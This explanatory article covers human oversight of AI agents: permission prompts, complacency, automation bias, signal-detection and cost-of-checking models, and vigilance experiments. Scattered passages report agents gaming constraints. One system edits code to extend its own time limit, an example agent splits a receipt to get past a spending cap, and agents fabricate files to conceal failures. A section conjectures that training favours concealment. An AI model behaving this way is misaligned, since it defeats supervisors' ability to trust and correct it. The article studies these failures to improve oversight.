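# Human oversight of AI agents: what it requires beyond approving actions

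## What an AI agent does and what supervising one involves

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, plans and carries out a multi-step task by calling tools. The tools might be a web browser, a file system, or a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can edit files, send emails or make payments, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them.

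Human oversight of an agent means supervising it so that a person can recognise and deal with its failures. The supervisor is the person responsible for the agent's conduct during a task, and in everyday use this is often the person who wanted the task done. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that such a user has to get their own work finished while also judging whether each step towards it is correct and safe. They add that testing before release cannot replace this judgement, because developers build agents to be flexible across uses and nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take.

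The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, which pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses one action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission by default before it runs commands or modifies files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this keeps users safe but leads over time to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Even a supervisor who never tired would need more than these prompts to oversee an agent.

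### One task from start to finish

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user asking an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, categorise the expense, and submit it through the company's system. It then carries out these steps in order.

The agent carries out its plan through a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the agent's permissions. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. The harness runs any requested call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop can run for hundreds of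 calls, and it ends when the model produces a message with no further tool call, which returns control to the user. The real output is whatever the agent changed along the way, such as files in Bolin's case or filed expenses in Anthropic's. The closing message may be a single sentence, and someone who reads only that sees the agent's claim about the work but not the work itself.

Suppose the company's system rejects the hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent has no record of the cap. In Anthropic's version, the agent pauses and asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If the user agrees, it adds what it finds to the plan and continues.

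The user can step in at several points. Before the task starts, they can choose which tools to switch on, require confirmation for every submission, or read the plan and correct it. While the agent runs, they can answer its question about the shared drive, watch its steps, or interrupt it. Afterwards, they can compare the filed expenses with the photos and read the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, results and stated reasons.

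These positions give very different views of the same task. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single call, while someone who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. The expense plan above, for example, is a good one, but it would look the same if the agent later misread a 1 as a 7.

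### The gap between goal, plan and execution

The agent in Anthropic's example asked about the cap. It might have done something else, since the request to submit some receipts didn't specify what to do if the system refused one. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between what a user asks for and what an agent does. The model may misread the user's intent when it turns the goal into a plan, or make a wrong assumption about something the user left out. Then, during execution, a tool may fail, or the agent may lose context or mishandle an unusual case.

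Their example is the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its testers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, though it should have tried to make the experiments run faster. It still reached a result, but without keeping to the testers' constraint.

People have long handed selected actions to machines, and Passi and Singh give airbags, environmental sensors and navigation apps as examples. The user of an agent also hands over discretion, the judgement about what procedure to follow. Zhu and Cai show how much discretion a short instruction can give an agent. "Handle my travel" leaves open how much the agent may spend, which airports are acceptable, whether a non-refundable ticket will do, and who may see the traveller's identity documents. The agent's actions will settle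 these questions, including any the user never thought about.

A supervisor has to check both whether each action ran without error and whether it was the right action to take. A result that looks correct is not reliable evidence of either. In the laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent's figures passed a numerical check even though the agent had used one fruit fly's data to represent the whole group.

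Passi and Singh grant that agents will fail less often as models improve, but they deny that the failures will disappear. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people relax and the remaining failures are harder to notice. That claim does not follow from the idea of a gap, and it needs evidence about how people behave when they monitor machines that nearly always work.

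### Four components and three practices

What would a supervisor need in order to manage the gap? Passi and Singh list four components of effective oversight.

*Knowledge* is an adequate understanding of what the system can do, where it fails and what its controls cover. Supervisors can easily misjudge what the controls cover. Bolin wrote in January 2026 that the Codex sandbox, which limits what commands can touch, applied only to the shell tool that Codex provided. Tools that a user connected from elsewhere had to enforce their own limits. A supervisor who did not know this could believe the whole agent was confined.

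*Observation* means being able to see and interpret what the agent is doing, including its intermediate steps, its assumptions and the information it retrieves. *Control* means directing how the agent works by restricting its tools and data, requiring confirmation for certain actions and forbidding others. *Intervention* means stepping in to fix a problem in time by pausing the agent, redirecting it, rolling back its changes or shutting it down.

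Passi and Singh's central argument is that intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the agents they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control, and less into knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done, and partly because the market rewards work that completes without friction.

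An approve button alone provides little oversight, as the expense task shows. Suppose the nightly cap is $200 and the hotel receipt is for $260. After the rejection, the agent files the receipt as $200 of lodging and $60 of meals, and the supervisor gets a permission prompt for each submission. Both amounts are within the rules and together they match the receipt, so the supervisor clicks "allow" on both.

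The button worked as its designers intended, but the supervisor did not know that agents sometimes satisfy a limit by working around it. They had not seen the earlier rejection, which triggered no prompt, and they had set no rule against splitting a receipt. The button only let them refuse one action at a time, which is part of intervention. It did not let them redirect the agent to a better approach or undo a submission already made. Deciding which actions should trigger a prompt does count as control in Passi and Singh's scheme, but that decision is made in the settings, before the task begins. Zhu and Cai note that if an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the person is only being notified and has no control.

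The components describe what a supervisor needs. Passi and Singh divide the supervisor's work into three practices, each done at a different point in the task.

Steering happens before the agent executes the task. It includes configuration, such as limits on folders, computing time or the number of tool calls, and guidance, such as revising the plan with the agent or supplying background it would otherwise have to guess. If the user spells out too many details, however, delegating the task saves nothing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of software developers, divides this early work into the settings people fix before they write any request and the planning they then do with the agent.

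Real-time monitoring takes place during the run. It lets the supervisor catch errors early, when a wrong assumption made at step three is still easy to correct at step four. By step sixty, the same assumption may be very hard to correct. Monitoring is difficult because the supervisor must interpret a changing stream of information at the agent's pace.

In post-hoc auditing, the supervisor examines the output after the agent has acted and reconstructs how the agent produced it. The supervisor is not under time pressure but may have a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log came to 7,230 words. Auditing also happens too late to stop actions that cannot be undone.

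Passi and Singh drew the four components from fieldwork and earlier scholarship. They did not measure how much each one contributes, and the list may not be complete. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out another oversight framework, which also covers whether the overseer has the authority and skill to act. It adds conditions that are less about the interface: whether the person is willing to intervene, whether several overseers can coordinate, and how much effort, delay and reputational damage an intervention would involve. For example, a supervisor might see the split hotel receipt, understand it, and have a working stop button, but not intervene because the report is due in ten minutes.

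### Terms for what goes wrong

Research on automation has its own vocabulary for lapses in supervision, most of it older than language models.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its risk warrants, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. For example, a supervisor who has seen an agent process forty expense reports correctly stops opening the trace, and misses that the agent charged the forty-first to the wrong project. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on complacency, finds three elements common to most definitions: a person is monitoring an automated system, they check it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. The second element is hard to apply because someone has to decide how much checking is enough, and a supervisor who deliberately checks only one low-value receipt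 in ten may be using their time well.

Automation bias is using an automated cue in place of one's own search for and weighing of information. A supervisor shows it when they confirm a payment by reading the agent's closing message and never look at the account. The bias produces two kinds of error, which Mosier and colleagues distinguish in a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes:

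- An *omission error* is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. The agent does not flag a duplicate receipt, the supervisor takes the silence as a sign that all is well, and the company pays twice.
- A *commission error* is following automated advice that is wrong. The agent recommends filing a private dinner as client entertainment, and the supervisor agrees with the company's policy open on the same screen.

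Researchers use these terms differently. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists both errors as results of complacency and treats an omission as a failure to act on an accurate signal. That is almost the reverse of Mosier and colleagues' case, in which no signal came. Complacency and bias also overlap in practice, since someone who relies on the agent's summary will probably also check less. It still helps to distinguish how much a person checks (complacency) from what they accept in place of checking (bias).

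Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A supervisor has it if they know that the agent is on the sixth receipt, that the hotel charge failed because of the cap, and that the agent will probably try again. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people lose this awareness as they shift from doing a task to passively receiving information about it, and then have to intervene at the moments that demand the most understanding.

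### Approving, watching and setting terms

A supervisor can approve each action, watch the agent and stop it if necessary, or set the terms in advance. Most real arrangements mix these, but they demand different things of the supervisor, and the difference is clearest when the supervisor does nothing. An agent that needs approval waits. An agent that is only being watched carries on, so an inattentive supervisor in effect approves everything. An agent working under terms set in advance carries on until it reaches a limit, and if software enforces that limit, the agent stops there even if nobody is watching.

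Approval therefore takes the most time, and it fails when people click without reading. Watching involves fewer interruptions but fails when attention drifts. Advance terms require little of the supervisor during the run, but they depend on a good mandate. A mandate is the goal, permitted resources, permitted kinds of action, prohibited outcomes and stopping conditions that a person sets for an agent. Advance terms fail when the mandate leaves out the case that arises, as with the split receipt. People also move between arrangements as they gain experience. Digital Watch reported in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* that experienced users tend to stop approving each step and interrupt more often instead.

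The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* use the related terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. As Passi and Singh explain them, a person in the loop approves or completes parts of the work, a person on the loop monitors from a distance and interrupts when necessary, and a person in command answers for the wider consequences of deploying the system. Being in command is therefore broader than writing the mandate for one task. Passi and Singh object that such phrases can make supervision sound like a matter of where to put a person. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires more than that. Overseers of high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it.

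Every kind of evidence about whether people can do these things has limits. Theories of attention can explain why a supervisor would miss a failure, but not how often supervisors do. In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the errors, so they know what there was to find and can identify causes, but the participants have little to lose. Usage records cover real work on a large scale, but they show only that someone clicked "allow", not whether that person had read the prompt. Interviews and fieldwork reveal people's reasons, usually in small groups. An incident report establishes that a failure can happen, but doesn't cover the runs that went well. Tests of agents and their safeguards measure one system under set conditions, often with no real supervisor present, and a trial of a remedy shows an improvement only for as long as the trial lasts. Zhu and Cai recommend judging evidence against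 the specific claim it is meant to support, and claims about oversight usually have several parts. For example, showing that permission prompts fail because people tire of them requires both an experiment to isolate the effect of tiring and records from real use to show that it happens outside the laboratory.

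## Theories of why people who monitor reliable machines miss failures

Passi and Singh's claim that a more reliable agent can be harder to oversee predates AI agents. Engineers and psychologists have made versions of it since at least the 1980s, mostly about people who monitor industrial plants and aircraft. Some of their explanations describe how automation affects a person's skill and attention. Others are more mathematical and imply that even a perfectly rational monitor would let many faults through once faults become rare.

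### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating control of an industrial process takes away what the operator needs to do the remaining work. Designers may regard people as unreliable and try to remove them, but they can only automate what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

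Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one and will then struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.

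Knowledge of how the process behaves fades too, since people recall best what they use often. They learn it mainly by acting on the process and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

Operators also lose track of the current state. Someone controlling a process keeps in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, which Bainbridge calls "working storage". This takes time to build up, so manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A person who has to take over suddenly must act without this preparation and with very little information.

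These problems affect operators when their job is hardest. Operators take over because something is wrong, so the usual actions may not work. They need more skill and a lighter workload than normal, but they have less skill and more to do.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on a monitoring task increases. Alarms can reduce the need for constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

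Bainbridge writes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person. Even a fully alert person cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The paper is a short argument built on other people's studies of process control, and some of it fits AI agents better than the rest. Bainbridge says that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap, and that the difficulty arises with systems that must keep running, such as aircraft in flight. Many agent tasks can be paused. The supervisor of an expense agent can stop it and spend an hour reading, so split-second manual skill matters little. Working storage still matters a great deal, because someone who stops the agent at the thirtieth receipt has to find out what it assumed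 about the first twenty-nine.

### Where the attention goes

Bainbridge explains why a person who has been monitoring a machine will handle its failure badly, but says less about what that person was attending to when they missed it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained complacency mainly in terms of attention. They found that it appears when a person has manual tasks that compete with the automated one. The person shifts attention from the automated task, which seems to be getting done anyway, to the manual tasks, which won't get done without them.

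On this account, complacency and automation bias are overlapping effects of how people allocate attention. A supervisor who accepts an agent's mistaken recommendation has not given enough attention to the information that contradicts it, even if that information is on the screen. If a supervisor writes a trip report while the agent files the receipts, the report takes attention they need both to open the trace and to question the agent's closing message.

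The theory has some support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* recounts that the automation's reliability affected how many failures people missed when they had several tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task. Moving the automated task to the middle of the screen did not cure complacency, which suggests that people can have something in view without attending to it. The paper also notes that favouring the manual task may be rational when the automation is very reliable.

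Competition between tasks does not obviously explain the vigilance decrement, however, since people in vigilance studies may have nothing to do but watch. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, suggest that stray thoughts can also compete for attention. Automation frees mental capacity that pilots could use to plan ahead, but in one simulator study, pilots who had no interaction with a highly automated system tended to think about unrelated matters. They also describe a model in which such lapses reinforce themselves. A person who takes in less understands the situation less well, so it holds their attention less and they take in even less.

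Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency leads to mind wandering or the reverse. If any thought can count as a competing task, the attention account can explain every missed failure. Researchers can test it only if they measure attention separately from the misses, for example by tracking people's eyes or asking them at intervals what they are thinking about.

### How much an ideal observer would miss

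Researchers can use signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, to calculate how many faults an ideal observer would catch if their skills never faded and their attention never wandered. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

Each item the observer inspects looks more or less suspicious. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The distance between the average suspicion of faulty and sound items, in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, d′. The observer flags everything above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. *Beyond detection rate*, a primer on signal detection theory, describes four possible outcomes: a hit (flagging a faulty item), a miss (passing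 a faulty item), a false alarm (flagging a sound item) and a correct rejection (passing a sound item).

The best place for the criterion depends on how common faults are and on what each outcome is worth. Let *p* be the share of items that are faulty. Let *M* be how much better a hit is than a miss, and *F* how much better a correct rejection is than a false alarm. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the best criterion, measured upwards from the average sound item, is:

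criterion = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M) ]

In an example with a sensitivity of 2 and equal payoffs (F = M), the logarithm is zero when half the items are faulty, so the criterion is 1, halfway between the two averages. The observer catches 84% of the faults and wrongly flags 16% of the sound items. When 1% of items are faulty, the expression inside the logarithm is 99, so the criterion rises to 3.3 and the observer catches about 10% of the faults.

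This drop can occur even when the observer examines every item as carefully as before, because the same evidence is less likely to indicate a fault when faults are rare. An item that looks exactly like the average fault has an 88% chance of being faulty when half of all items are. When only one in a hundred is faulty, an item with the same appearance has a 7% chance, and the observer does better to pass it. Among 10,000 agent actions with 100 faults, an observer using the old criterion would catch 84 faults but raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. With the new criterion, the observer makes about 95 mistakes in all, compared with 100 for someone who approves everything without looking, so at these payoffs careful inspection brings very little benefit.

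Equal payoffs are rarely realistic for an agent that can delete files or make payments. Raising the cost of a miss pulls the criterion back down:

| Payoff from catching a fault (M), compared with sparing a sound action (F) | Criterion | Faults caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 sound actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.30 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 times as large | 2.15 | 44 | about 160 |
| 99 times as large | 1.00 | 84 | about 1,570 |

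When catching a fault matters 99 times as much as avoiding a false alarm, the stakes cancel the rarity of faults. The observer is then as watchful as when half the items were faulty, but also interrupts a great deal of sound work. Better evidence is less disruptive. If it raised the observer's sensitivity from 2 to 3, they would catch 49 of the 100 faults even at equal payoffs, with only about a dozen false alarms.

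People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a visual search experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. People generally shift their criterion when faults become rarer, though by less than the ideal observer would, but a rise in misses does not by itself prove that this shift caused it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers disengage more often when there is little to find. The cause matters in practice because a higher penalty for misses should shift a person's criterion but may do less for someone whose mind is wandering.

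### When checking is worth its cost

The ideal observer inspects every item for free. A supervisor has to spend time opening the trace or comparing the output with its sources, and so must first decide whether to look at all. The simplest rule is to check when

(chance of a fault) × (chance that checking finds it) × (loss if it gets through) > cost of checking

Suppose an agent pays supplier invoices and gets 2% of them wrong. A check takes $10 worth of the supervisor's time and finds 80% of errors, and each wrong payment costs the company $2,000. Checking an invoice saves the company 0.02 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $32 on average, so the company would want every invoice checked. But for the supervisor, a wrong payment means only a lost hour and an awkward meeting, which they would pay perhaps $300 to avoid. The check is therefore worth $4.80 to them, less than the $10 of time it takes, so they skip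 it.

The company wants checks as long as the error rate is above about 0.6%, but the supervisor stops checking once it falls below about 4.2%. Because of this gap, a better agent can lead to worse results. When the agent errs on 5% of invoices, the check is worth $12 to the supervisor, so the supervisor does it and 1% of invoices go out wrong. When an upgrade cuts the error rate to 2%, the supervisor stops checking and 2% go out wrong, even though nobody has become careless or misjudged the agent.

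Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a general version of this conflict. In their main numerical example, the worker loses 6 units when a task fails and the institution loses 12. The worker can do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A tiny change in how good the worker is at finding errors can change which option is best for them. Workers who are good at checking become more valuable to the institution, while others rationally delegate too much and become less valuable. The numbers are illustrative, so the model shows that checking can collapse without bias, but not how common this is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that shallow review of an agent's code becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful.

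Checking can also be more or less thorough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models it as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to turn up a defect. In the paper's main example, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed defect takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts are defective. Above that threshold, the best amount of checking leaves about 0.85% of finished drafts defective, whatever the AI's error rate. That amount is about 12 minutes per draft for an AI that errs in 10% of drafts and about 4 minutes for one that errs in 2%. Improving the AI therefore saves time but does not reduce defects in the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold.

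The calculation assumes that the supervisor knows the AI's error rate, and overestimating the AI's reliability loses more time than underestimating it. On Lijo's figures, someone who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once missed defects are counted. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only about 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve, but over-trust leads to less checking under any curve. Establishing that an AI no longer needs checking also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.85%, a person would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

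How well a rule like this works depends on the losses it takes into account. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an agent's task, counts only time. It suggests that future versions include money and risk, as well as compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. It also proposes that users keep checking a very reliable agent because, as errors become rare, checks serve less to catch them and more to keep users' trust in line with what the agent can do.

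### The dispute over "complacency"

A missed fault is poor evidence of complacency if a rational monitor would also have missed it. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". According to the aviation safety site SKYbrary, a fair accusation would have to show that the person looked at something less often than was optimal in the circumstances, and the optimal rate is very hard to determine when someone is supervising a complex system.

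Inferring complacency from the miss is also circular. An investigator finds that a supervisor overlooked a bad payment, concludes that the supervisor was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason for the miss.

One reply to this circularity is to measure where operators look instead of inferring inattention from the failures they miss. Eye-tracking studies have found that operators who missed automation failures looked at the relevant part of the screen less than other operators did. This does not establish that they looked at it less than they should have.

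Another reply is to calculate the best way to divide attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation with one automated task among several, by assigning a penalty to each possible division. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently. But their monitoring improved over time, which one would not expect if complacency were the cause.

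A standard for how much people should check is possible, but it depends on the model behind it. In the flight simulation, the best rate of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas under Lijo's assumptions, a more reliable AI should be checked less. The standard also depends on whose losses are counted. A supervisor who skips the invoice check is negligent by the company's figures, even if skipping it is sensible given the supervisor's own losses. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore strongest against using "complacency" to explain a particular accident after the fact. It is weaker against a claim that people check too little by a standard set in advance, such as one a company could set for its invoices.

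### Careless approvals as training signals

The theories so far assume that the machine stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent could also change in response to poor supervision. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents by task completion and user disapproval rates. A tired supervisor may approve quickly and accept any rationale that reads well. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs would make the next supervisor less careful, and the cycle would repeat. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the approval that developers measure differs from the correct, properly examined action they want.

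The argument holds only if approval depends on how the work looks. A supervisor who approves everything teaches the agent nothing, because every output earns the same reward. Suppose an agent runs into a problem and can either report it or leave it out. Supervisors approve 80% of the honest reports, since some of them stop to ask questions. They approve every report that omits the problem unless they open the trace and discover it. If they open 30% of traces, they approve the omission 70% of the time, so training favours honesty. If they open only 5%, they approve it 95% of the time. In this example, training favours concealment when supervisors open fewer than 20% of traces.

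There is evidence for several of the links. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that validated them more often, so approval can reward something other than accuracy. They also cite a study in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they could not reach. The study shows that agents can exploit a gap in inspection, but it does not show that careless approvals taught them to do so.

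Having more people approve each action would not necessarily reduce missed failures. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data for AI systems missed more targets as targets became rarer. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but not in one condition where 10% of items were targets, because individuals there missed more than half of the targets.

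The loop as a whole remains a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and based it on other people's studies rather than running an experiment. Much depends on how heavily developers weigh everyday approvals in training, and on whether they compare those approvals with an independent measure of quality, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The growing use of feedback from AI models in place of people reduces the influence of tired supervisors, but it also removes attentive ones who might have corrected the agent. Researchers could test the loop directly by training one copy of an agent on approvals from rested supervisors and another on approvals from tired ones, then comparing how often each copy reports its own problems.

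## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automation and following automated advice

Psychologists have tested these theories by planting faults in simulated tasks and counting how many of the faults people catch. In some experiments people watch a machine work and in others they receive its advice, whereas someone supervising an AI agent does both.

### Watching for rare signals

The oldest of these experiments grew out of a 1943 commission to find out why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The psychologist Norman Mackworth, who took on the commission, reduced the job to watching a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small jumps, about one a second. Now and then, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, and participants had to press a button when they saw it.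 They typically did this for two hours.

Mackworth published the results in 1948. After half an hour, people had lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency, and the air force shortened radar operators' shifts. A double jump is as easy to see in the second hour as in the first minute, so the decline must come from the watcher. The finding is robust, and *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since Mackworth, shows similar curves from three laboratories. In one experiment it describes, people responded more and more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, then improved after an interruption.

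The signals in those three laboratories came about 30 times an hour. Serious failures by an agent may be days apart, and they rarely look as distinct as a double jump. The clock test therefore supports the modest claim that a person can't be relied on to stay alert while watching an agent's steps scroll past for an afternoon.

### Sharing attention with reliable automation

Unlike Mackworth's participants, the forty people in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) had a machine to rely on. In four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation, they tracked a moving target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and participants had to detect those themselves.

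For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation kept changing. Some of the constant automation had the low share, so consistent performance seems to have made people less watchful even when the automation performed poorly.

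The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which supports the attention account of complacency. Gouraud and colleagues report that people in the same study who monitored by hand detected over 70% of malfunctions, and that this rate fell substantially once the automation took over and they had other tasks to do.

People do not give unreliable automation their full attention either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a later experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand.

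These conditions resemble everyday use of an agent, since people mostly delegate a task so that they can do something else. The problem went away in the experiment when people had nothing else to do, but requiring that of supervisors would remove much of the reason for having an agent. The comparison is weaker on reliability, because an agent's reliability varies from one step to the next. It may be excellent at transcribing receipts and poor at handling exceptions to company policy. This variation could keep a supervisor alert, as switching did in the experiment, but only if the supervisor notices it.

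### Taking over when automation fails

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied how people deal with an automation failure once they have noticed it. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and had to carry on when it failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The amount of control they had kept before the failure strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

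Professionals lose awareness in this way too. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Endsley and Rodgers in which air traffic controllers watched recordings of traffic they were not directing and were poor at spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. Willems and Truitt found that controllers in similar conditions answered questions about the traffic more slowly and remembered less of it as traffic grew heavier.

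Which part of the work the machine takes over also matters. Endsley and Kaber compared several divisions of labour in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), with thirty people working on a simulated control task. While the automation worked, participants did best when it carried out the chosen actions, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This is a concern for AI agents because they carry out actions, unlike chatbots.

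*Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A higher degree generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. These harms grew most sharply when machines went from only analysing information for a person to also choosing what to do.

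An agent that plans and acts is well past that point. A supervisor who asks it only to gather the receipts and list the problem cases, and then decides each case personally, is back on the other side. The supervisor loses some of the time saved but stays better prepared for a failure. It is hard to say how much better prepared, because the experiments mostly tested people taking over under time pressure, which an agent's supervisor often does not face.

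### Following an aid that is sometimes wrong

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both omission and commission errors. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a map for waypoints to report, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

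The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction for six, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows the average number each group got right.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
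| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Scoring was lenient for both groups, since pressing any button counted as noticing an unannounced event. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

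The aid still improved the overall score. It produced about 11 more correct responses on routine events and caused about 6 errors that students without it did not make. If each of those errors did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on a routine event, the students would have been better off without the aid. An aid can therefore raise the average score and still do more harm than good when the failures people stop catching are the more harmful ones.

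The students also added very little to the aid. Someone who acted only on its announcements would have scored 88, and the students averaged 88.7. They responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events the aid got wrong, but they made mistakes on five that it had handled correctly. This is perhaps the experiment's most discouraging result for an agent's supervisor, because the students had perfect evidence and had been warned that the aid was fallible.

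### Why the students followed it

Excessive trust does not explain these errors well, because the students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated afterwards that it had been right only about 82% of the time.

Competition for attention does not fully explain them either. Students with the aid followed the moving target no more accurately than students without it, and they found the experiment just as difficult. If the aid had freed them to concentrate on their manual task, they should have been more accurate.

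Errors were more common among students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map. The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions followed. Students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" suggests a single cause, when several mechanisms can lead a person to miss what an alerting system does not flag. Organisations that see only over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of those mechanisms.

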